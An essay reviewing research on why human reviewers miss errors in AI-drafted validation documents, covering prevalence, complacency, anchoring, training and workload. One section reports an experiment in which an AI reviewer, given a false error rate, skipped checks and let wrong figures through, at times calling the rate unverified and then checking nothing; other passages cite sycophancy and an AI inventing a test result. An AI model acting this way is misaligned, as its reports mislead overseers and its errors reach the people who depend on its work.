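Real searchers seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, d′ fell slightly when targets were rare, but the criterion shifted much more. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that people searching for rare targets seem to give up sooner.

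The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change raised the detection of rare targets. That change added bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, as would be expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one.

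An experiment suggests a simpler cause, mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups.

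That would make boredom a more important problem to fix than a reviewer's criterion. But researchers can't randomly assign people to mind-wander, and the finding relies on people's reports of their own thoughts. Finding a T also differs from finding an omission in a test case, because the T is on the screen.

### Complacency after a reliable run

Complacency depends on what the reviewer has learned about the machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, over four half-hour sessions for some participants, and switched between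 high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. Both groups had worked equally long, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the difference. The constant condition included routines with low reliability, so the comparison does not establish that better automation makes people more complacent, and predictability may matter as much as quality.

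When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on dividing attention among tasks. A validation specialist who reviews AI drafts between meetings and other deadlines is at greater risk of complacency than one who only reviews, and the risk should fall after the tool makes a visible mistake.

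The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it.

The label also assumes that there is a right amount of checking, since it means checking "less than the error rate warrants," but researchers often haven't measured that amount. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates it for a flight simulation of this kind and compares it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less economically than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

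### Anchoring on the proposal

Anchoring means that a judgment stays close to a value the person has already seen. A reviewer who reads a proposed answer tends to adjust it instead of working out a new one. Anchoring would therefore lead reviewers to miss errors even when errors are common and the tool is new, and to repeat the tool's particular errors.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of image. Participants who had this help made mistakes on that type and almost none on the others. The task was easy, so the AI's advice probably caused these mistakes.

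Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they saw the AI's explanation first.

These results don't show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any answer already on the page. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

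Teachers corrected the same harsh mark less when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a colleague. Their final marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark under the AI label and 1.38 points under the colleague label, a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and region, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label.

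With the lenient mark, the average gap was 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI. Teachers therefore corrected the AI slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Under both labels, many of the teachers' marks remained well short of the fair mark. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been 3 points off, and on average teachers closed only around half of that gap or less, even though the list in front of them gave the answer. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to strong anchoring. That is plausible, but no group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so some of the remaining gap may come from teachers' ordinary grading habits.

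Their explanation for the AI label's effect is less convincing. They argue that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they saw the AI as competent, but the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence that experts sometimes resist AI. Radiologists in the study gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and having the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. Two readings of the same scan share much of their evidence, so agreement between them should add less confidence than agreement between two unrelated tests. The study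 compares AI with the radiologists' own judgment rather than a colleague's, so it doesn't contradict the result for the harsh mark. But it shows that simply making people trust AI less could make some reviewers worse.

### Fluency taken for truth

If Henrichmann is right about "cognitive ease", a reviewer will miss more errors in a polished draft than in a clumsy one with the same content. In that case, better writing could make a tool more dangerous even if the tool made no more errors than before.

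The evidence from reviews of AI output is thin. Physicians in the Columbia study deferred to explanations, which fits the prediction, but an explanation adds arguments as well as good prose, and either could have persuaded them. The emissions experiment suggests that fluency alone does not explain most misses. All its claims used the same simple sentence structure, yet participants caught far more of the digit errors than of the rule violations.

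Fluency may still matter in validation, for the more practical reason that it removes a cue reviewers use. When people write test cases, poor formatting and vague wording are often signs that the author was in a hurry or did not understand the system, so experienced reviewers learn to look harder at such documents. AI writes good and bad test cases in the same style, so in signal detection terms, d′ falls although the reviewer has not changed. No known experiment has tested this on validation documents.

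### How much checking is worth the time?

A reviewer also has to decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search, using mathematics that the US Navy's analysts developed in the 1940s. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If the error is there, a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability

s(*V*) = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

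where κ ("kappa") is the average time needed to find it. With κ = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. Every further minute finds less, because fewer errors remain.

Repairing an error takes *R* minutes. An escaped error costs *c* minutes later on, often somebody else's. The expected total, apart from the time to produce the draft, is

*V* + *q* × [s(*V*) × *R* + (1 − s(*V*)) × *c*].

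The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/κ, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute pays for itself only if *q* × (*c* − *R*)/κ is greater than 1, which means that *q* must exceed

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

Below this error rate, checking takes more time than it saves. Above it, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves only one minute. After *V* minutes, the probability that the draft still contains an unfound error is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), so the reviewer should stop when this falls to *q*†, which takes *V* = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. The share of drafts that leave the review with an error is then *q*†, however high it was at the start.

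Lijo's example uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so that an escaped error costs ten hours. The threshold *q*† is then 5/590, or about 0.85%, which gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Detection rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
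| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

If the AI's share of faulty drafts fell from 5% to 1%, checking 200 test cases would take under 3 hours instead of about 30, but between one and two errors would escape in both cases. Fewer errors escape only when the error rate falls below *q*†, where the reviewer stops checking altogether. A company would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that a tool has reached that point.

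The threshold itself can move. If a clearer layout halved κ, it would also halve *q*† and with it the share of escaped errors.

All this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose the reviewer believes that errors are *m* times rarer than they are, but still checks a little. The reviewer saves κ × ln *m* minutes of checking, and *m* times as many errors escape. The extra escapes number (*m* − 1) × *q*† per draft and cost *c* − *R* minutes each, which comes to κ × (*m* − 1). The net loss from over-trust is therefore

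κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

With κ = 5 and *m* = 10, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, partly by not making needed repairs, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore err towards overestimating it.

The rate of escaped errors stays flat only for certain shapes of the search curve. Lijo shows that over-trust never slows the review or reduces the number of errors that escape, whatever the curve. A more serious problem for validation is that the formula assumes the reviewer can find any error given enough time, but more time with the requirement and the test would not expose the audit-trail error.

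### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

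When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common. The formula recommends a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three quarters of cases, and at 10% or above it always checked all nine.

Lijo then gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% and told it the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of them, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it let no errors through. Using the stated time values, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes.

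The misinformed reviewer missed errors only because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did look one up, it corrected the figure. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help much, since 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

As Lijo points out, the experiment is not direct evidence about people. It used one model, with the costs written into its instructions, and people may react differently to a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, for instance, found that a warning made human participants less likely to adopt an AI's errors. But the experiment does distinguish reviewers who never open the evidence from those who open it and still accept the wrong answer, two failures that look identical in an approval record.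 Rarity and complacency mostly predict the first failure, while anchoring and fluency mostly predict the second.

### Bias or a reasonable use of time?

Researchers disagree about whether missed errors show faulty thinking or a sensible response to low stakes and scarce time.

Skipping checks can be a sensible economy when reviewers lose less time to an escaped error than the company does. Suppose the company loses 600 minutes, but only 60 of them are the reviewer's. With κ = 5 and *R* = 10, the reviewer's own threshold for checking is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If 5% of drafts are faulty, even an unbiased reviewer does best by not checking at all. An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Lijo cites, found that people do weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had no other tasks. *Graded prioritisation of targets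 in search* found that people located rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets carried a higher reward.

Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that the word "complacent" blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Even someone who samples a reliable system at a sensible rate will miss some failures.

Other results are hard to explain as saving effort. The Greek teachers barely needed to search, because their list showed which answers were right. The effort and the stakes were the same under both labels, yet the teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it was labelled as an AI's. The people who classified dark and light cells could do the task almost perfectly without help. The 2010 review also concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Rewards have limits too. Rarity had a stronger effect than reward when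 the two conflicted, and the bonus in the emissions experiment made no difference.

If reviewers are saving effort, a company should make checking easier and more rewarding. It could give them more time, put the evidence next to each claim, tell them the tool's measured error rate and send missed errors back to the person who approved them. Lecturing them about automation bias would achieve little, because they are already doing what they are rewarded for.

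If the cause is bias, giving reviewers more time or raising the stakes will help less than hoped, because the AI's answer has already shaped their judgment. The company would then need to change what reviewers see and when, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

The evidence supports both explanations, probably for different errors. A reviewer who skips the evidence for 200 similar test cases is more likely to be short of time than misled. One who opens the audit-trail evidence, sees entries in the log and agrees that the test is adequate took the time to check and still missed the error. Saving time can't explain that error, but anchoring could, and so could not knowing what the log should contain.

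## How far does training improve error detection?

A reviewer who doesn't know what an audit trail has to record will approve a test that only opens the log. Giving the reviewer fewer documents, more time or a stricter form would not change that decision. If the form required a justification, the reviewer would write that the log exists and contains entries, and a colleague with the same gap in knowledge would agree. The best argument for training is that process changes can make a reviewer look properly at a test, but they help only if the reviewer can recognise an inadequate one.

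Henrichmann's claim that training alone won't solve the problem is compatible with this, since training can be necessary without being sufficient. Training can provide at least four things: knowledge of the subject, familiarity with the mistakes a particular tool makes, names for the biases, and practice with feedback. A short AI course may offer only one or two of these, and the evidence for each is different.

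### Knowledge of the subject

The most informative trial on teaching people to find planted errors comes from medical publishing and did not involve AI. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) studied 609 peer reviewers at the BMJ. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers reporting randomised trials. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-taught package and a third got no training. Both courses covered what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, so they mostly taught subject knowledge.

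| Group | Major errors found before training (paper 1) | Two to three months after training (paper 2) | About six months later (paper 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | About 2.6 of 9 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | About 2.6 of 9 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | About 2.6 of 9 | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers detected 24% of the errors without training, 33% after the workshop and 35% after the self-taught package. Trained reviewers caught about one more error in every nine than untrained reviewers did, but still missed about six.

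By the third paper, the difference between the trained and untrained groups was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the first paper and for multiple comparisons. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (2022) takes this as a sign that the benefit didn't last and that repeated sessions might work better, but the trained groups found slightly more errors on the third paper than on the second. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. The third paper's errors may have been easier to find, or two rounds of reviewing may have been useful practice.

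Some of the gain may have lasted. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of ten trials, found only one that measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of 9 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures closely match the BMJ's third paper. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.20 to 0.90 errors. Cochrane rates this as low-certainty evidence of a slight improvement.

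Reviewers did best on a textbook fault, biased randomisation. In the follow-up analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, more than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found this fault. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to find most major errors, particularly those concerning the context of a study. The audit-trail error also concerns context.

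Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All the papers were bad, so rejection was the right recommendation. But without a sound paper in the trial, we can't tell how much the training raised d′, the ability to tell bad papers from good ones, and how much it just made reviewers harsher.

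*Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* examined both error detection and false alarms among university students of English who took a one-semester writing course that trained them in peer review. By the end, they found more surface errors and flagged correct text as wrong much less often, so their d′ for surface errors must have risen. They got no better at finding problems with a text as a whole. For validation, improvement on whole-text problems would be more useful, because software can already find most surface errors.

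Longer experience seems to help more than a short course. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants judged tutoring decisions with AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%, a modest advantage for the tutors. People with years of experience may also differ from novices in other ways.

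A company may therefore gain more by choosing a different reviewer than by training the current one. A laboratory analyst who has watched colleagues share a login already knows why attribution matters. A one-day course is unlikely to give a documentation specialist the same knowledge of every system under review.

### The tool's typical mistakes

Henrichmann advises companies to run a new tool on validation packages they have already completed and trust. Comparing the tool's drafts with the finished documents reveals what he calls its "characteristic mistakes", which reviewers can then learn to look for.

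Which mistakes are worth teaching? Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for any pattern in a model's errors:

coverage = wrong outputs with the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs with the pattern ÷ correct outputs with the pattern

Suppose that 30 of the 200 test cases in the earlier example come from one-line requirements, and that these 30 include 6 of the 10 faulty ones. The pattern "one-line requirement" then has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 6/24, or 0.25. Reviewers who know this pattern can concentrate on 15% of the package, which contains 60% of the errors. A vaguer pattern such as "complex requirement" might cover more errors, but it would also cover so many sound test cases that it would hardly narrow the search.

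Stringham and colleagues applied the measures to school mathematics problems, counting a type of problem as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5. GPT-3.5-turbo had five teachable types, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are old, and a lower threshold would have made more types count as teachable. Still, if better models have fewer teachable types, reviewers will learn less from this kind of lesson. The lesson may also go out of date when the vendor changes the model.

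People can learn such patterns without making better decisions. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching the patterns helped participants predict when the model would fail, but it did not make the answers they produced with the model more accurate. One possible explanation is that people knew the model was probably wrong but could not solve the problem themselves. That inability matters less in validation, where a reviewer can send a doubtful test back without writing a better one. But the reviewer still has to tell the 6 faulty tests from the 24 sound ones, which takes knowledge of the system.

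### Being told about failures and living through them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) shows how much it matters whether people experience a tool's failures or only hear about them. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter gave all the students feedback on the faults they had detected.

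In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and stayed silent about the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. Researchers on automation call this an *omission error*, meaning that a person fails to act because the machine gave no alarm. (An omission in a document is a different thing.)

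The last fault came with a false diagnosis. Following a machine's wrong recommendation is a *commission error*, and 74% of the students made it, at nearly equal rates in the two groups. Experiencing silent failures had taught students to watch only for silent failures. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

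Of the students who followed the aid's false diagnosis, about 80% had skipped some of the relevant information. The other 20% had opened everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. Better checking habits could have helped the first group, but the second needed help interpreting what they saw.

The samples were tiny, and one advantage of training was short-lived. When the aid stayed silent a second time in the test, 22% of the warned-only group missed the fault, against 18% of the trained group. The warned-only group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the trained group had from training, but in a laboratory the first real failure may mean a bad batch.

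Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function people rely on. A traceability agent might fail to report a missing test, or it might give a false diagnosis by linking the audit-trail requirement to an inadequate test and reporting full coverage. Reviewers who practise only on the first kind of failure may remain just as likely to accept the inadequate test.

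### Names for the biases

Henrichmann wants reviewers to know failure modes by name, including automation bias and sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with its user.

When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two-person crews and people working alone with automated aids, training that focused on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This result is encouraging for validation, because relying on the tool's output to approve a thin test is closer to a commission error than an omission error. It also qualifies the 2010 review's statement that training cannot prevent automation bias, since training can still reduce it.

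The trial people cite most often against AI training can't settle how far training improves error detection, because it had no untrained comparison group. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

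The physicians with accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages appear to include the three cases where both groups had accurate advice, so the difference on the other three was probably larger. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

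*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one planted error that the physicians faced, in the case of a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electromyogram that was not in the case file. A physician could have noticed the missing test by checking the file, without any knowledge of neurology.

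The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable. But as Bihorac points out, everyone had taken the course, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. The result is compatible with a benefit of zero or of 20 points. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign the course at random. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested an added nudge on 72 physicians, who again were all AI-trained.

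Recent studies with a less-trained comparison group give mixed results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, these pupils and a control group, 116 in all, solved science problems with a chatbot. Half of the prompts suggested to them left out important information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, against 66.7% in the control group, while both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. However, pupils were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and it included practice as well as explanation. It did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is much of what a validation reviewer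 does.

Adults gained less in a randomised experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026). Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. All watched a video introducing sycophancy. Some then learned more about it and how to prompt against it, for example by leaving out their own assumptions, while the others got general prompting tips. The deeper training made the AI less likely to repeat a participant's wrong items in the same positions. But just as many of the participants' errors carried over into the AI's advice, and their final rankings were no more accurate than those of the other group.

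A one-sentence warning can have some effect. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified simple images with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the images of that type, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those given no information. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The warning did not make students reject good advice more often, so it seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

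But the students could see the right answer if they looked, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know what the log should contain can't. The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed the AI most often. In the third experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

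A banner on every screen is probably a poor way to deliver such a warning. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reacted badly to general cautions about AI and better to specific requests to verify results. The study concerns which messages people prefer rather than how well they catch errors, but a reviewer can at least act on a request to check whether an administrator's changes leave an entry.

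### Practice with feedback

Practice improves error detection only if reviewers find out what they missed, and in daily review they rarely do. A reviewer who approves a test that checks too little usually hears nothing more about it.

Some feedback is too vague to help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no improvement in review quality, although the results varied widely. The feedback was a copy of the editor's rating, which didn't identify the errors reviewers had missed, so these trials provide little evidence about feedback on specific misses.

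*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that explaining each mistake to students did not reliably improve learning more than just showing them the correct answer, and tailoring the explanation to the student made no detectable difference. Learning did improve when an AI tutor asked questions after each error until the student reached the right answer, but these students also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the gain.

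Bihorac describes a similar result from a 2026 trial with medical students in China. Some practised with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, some could ask an AI for answers, and some worked alone. A week later, without AI, 24.6% of the first group correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of the second and 9% of the third. The test was a single case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the students who entered the trial. Neither study measured whether people got better at finding errors in someone else's work, but both suggest that trainers should make reviewers find missed errors themselves.

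### An exercise with trusted packages

Henrichmann's trial run on completed packages can also provide practice material. No known study has tested such an exercise on validation staff, but the results above suggest how to design the exercise.

The company picks several packages that it trusts and that the trainees did not work on. It must first remove the finished packages from the tool's reference material, or the tool might simply copy the approved tests. The tool then drafts the test cases again from the original requirements, specifications and risk assessments. Software removes the structural errors, and two experts mark the substantive ones. The experts should judge each draft against the requirement and the risk assessment, because a draft that differs from the approved test may be just as good, and the approved test may itself test too little. If they can't agree on a draft, they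 leave it out.

If the drafts don't contain enough errors, the experts can plant more. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes using a second prompt to rewrite a chatbot's answer so that it stays fluent and keeps its style but becomes materially wrong. For validation, the prompt could instruct a model to remove the step in which the tester tries to switch off the log, and to smooth over the gap. An expert then confirms that the result is inadequate. Following Bahner and colleagues, the material should include both false assurances, such as a thin test marked as full coverage in the matrix, and silent gaps, such as an untested requirement that the agent didn't report.

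The experts sort the material into three sets of 24 items, with 6 faulty items in each set. At ten minutes per item, a set takes four hours. This 25% error rate is much higher than in real work, but at 5% a set would contain about one error, too few to learn from. Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in ordinary work, so the exercise measures learning and not the everyday detection rate. Too many errors could also put people off a useful tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people AI output with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%, and those who saw more errors used the AI less. The trainer should therefore tell reviewers at the end how often the tool is wrong in practice.

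In the first round, each reviewer works alone on one set, with access to the risk assessment and system configuration, and accepts or rejects every item. For each rejection, the reviewer writes a sentence on what the item fails to check. The rejection counts as a catch only if that sentence identifies the real fault.

The trainer then returns each missed error without the answer and asks what the system could get wrong and still pass. For the audit-trail test, the reviewer might first suggest that the log could be empty, which the test would detect. The trainer then asks who can edit the log, which leads the reviewer towards immutability. The trainer names the tool's pattern, or the bias that may have contributed, only after the reviewer has identified the missing checks. They review false alarms the same way, because a reviewer who rejected a sound test has also misunderstood something.

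The second round follows two to three months later with a new set, and the third about six months after that. Different reviewers should get the sets in different orders, so that an easy set doesn't look like progress. Untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial also improved, so a company with enough staff should have half its reviewers complete the first two rounds before training. Asking participants whether the course helped can't replace these tests. In the same trial, 81% of those who answered after the workshop expected their reviews to improve.

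The results need both hits and false alarms. Suppose the average reviewer produces one of these scores:

| Result | Errors caught | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 of 6 | 1 of 18 | 1.2 |
| After training, if reviewers discriminate better | 4 of 6 | 1 of 18 | 2.0 |
| After training, if reviewers are only more suspicious | 4 of 6 | 4 of 18 | 1.2 |

The detection rate doubles after training in both cases, but reviewers have learned to tell an inadequate test from an adequate one only in the first. Six errors are too few to assess one reviewer, so the company should pool all reviewers' results.

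If the third round shows that reviewers have lost the gain, the company can repeat the exercise with fresh drafts. It should also do so when the vendor replaces the model. If reviewers still catch most errors in the exercise but keep missing them in daily work, they can recognize a bad test, and more training is unlikely to help. The cause is more likely to be the conditions under which they review.

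## How do workload, time on task and rotation affect what reviewers catch?

A reviewer who can recognise an inadequate test may still approve one when it is the hundredth document of the day. Henrichmann therefore advises limiting how much each person reviews and rotating reviewers. Several other professions have capped workloads for decades, and researchers have tested the assumption about declining attention that underlies some of those caps.

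### Caps on volume and time

In cervical screening, cytotechnologists look through a microscope for abnormal cells on slides that are mostly normal. US law allows each of them at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours, which leaves an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide at that limit. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The rule, reproduced on omb.report, forbids laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target. Laboratories must also set a limit for each person and reassess it at least every six months.

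The number chosen for the legal cap on slides per day has little research behind it. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, links the law to a 1987 newspaper report on cut-rate laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some screeners then had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The cytopathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". She also said recent studies had found lower detection at higher volumes, and she credits the cap with much of the improvement in cytology since 1988. Laboratories adopted other safeguards in the same period, so it is hard to know how much the cap contributed.

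Others have chosen lower figures. California allows 80 slides a day. Draft New York State standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026) set limits of 80 gynecologic slides, or 100 slides of mixed types. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, published a recommendation to average no more than 70.

A maximum workload easily becomes the normal one. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had their personal limit set at the legal maximum, although the law requires limits based on individual performance. He had also never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone had screened too many slides.

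Partly automated screening, in which a device picks out the parts of a slide that a person should look at, made workload harder to count. The 100-slide rule predates these devices, as Roberson (2012) pointed out in a public comment asking regulators for flexibility. FDA eventually decided that a slide counts as half if the person looks only at the selected parts, and as one and a half if the person then examines the whole slide too. A validation department could weight its documents similarly, so that confirming an identifier counts for much less than judging whether test evidence is adequate.

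Airports limit reviewing time instead of the number of items. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes without a pause, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. This kind of rule comes from laboratory research on attention, which may not apply to reviewing documents.

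### How fast is too fast?

The advice software developers hear most often about code review speed comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software. SmartBear studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommends reviewing no more than 400 lines of code at a time, at under 500 lines an hour. The study counted defects found per line without knowing how many defects the code contained, so some of the fast reviews may have found few because the code was simple.

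Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, provide better, independent evidence. They used records from a training programme in which developers reviewed their own programs and logged the defects that surfaced later, which let them estimate the share that reviews caught. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after adjustment for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. But the developers were checking small programs they had written themselves, which is very different from checking an AI's draft about someone else's system.

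No one has established an equivalent speed for test cases, but we can use Lijo's search formula to illustrate the effect of a cap. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day, 5% of the test cases are faulty, and finding an error takes five minutes on average. The detection rate for a reviewer who spends *V* minutes on each test case is then 1 − e^(−*V*/5).

| Test cases per day | Minutes for each | Detection rate | Errors found per day | Errors that escape per day |
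|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.6 | 85% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 62% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 38% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 21% | 2.1 | 7.9 |

The reviewer who checks 200 test cases in a day finds more errors that day than anyone else in the table, and would look the most productive in a log of corrections. At 25 cases a day, the same 200 would take eight days, but about 1.5 errors would escape instead of 7.9. The five-minute figure is invented, so the table can't be used to set an actual limit. The table also covers only errors that more time would expose, which excludes the audit-trail error.

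### Does attention decline during a session?

In the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this drop the *vigilance decrement* and have reproduced it in many laboratory tasks.

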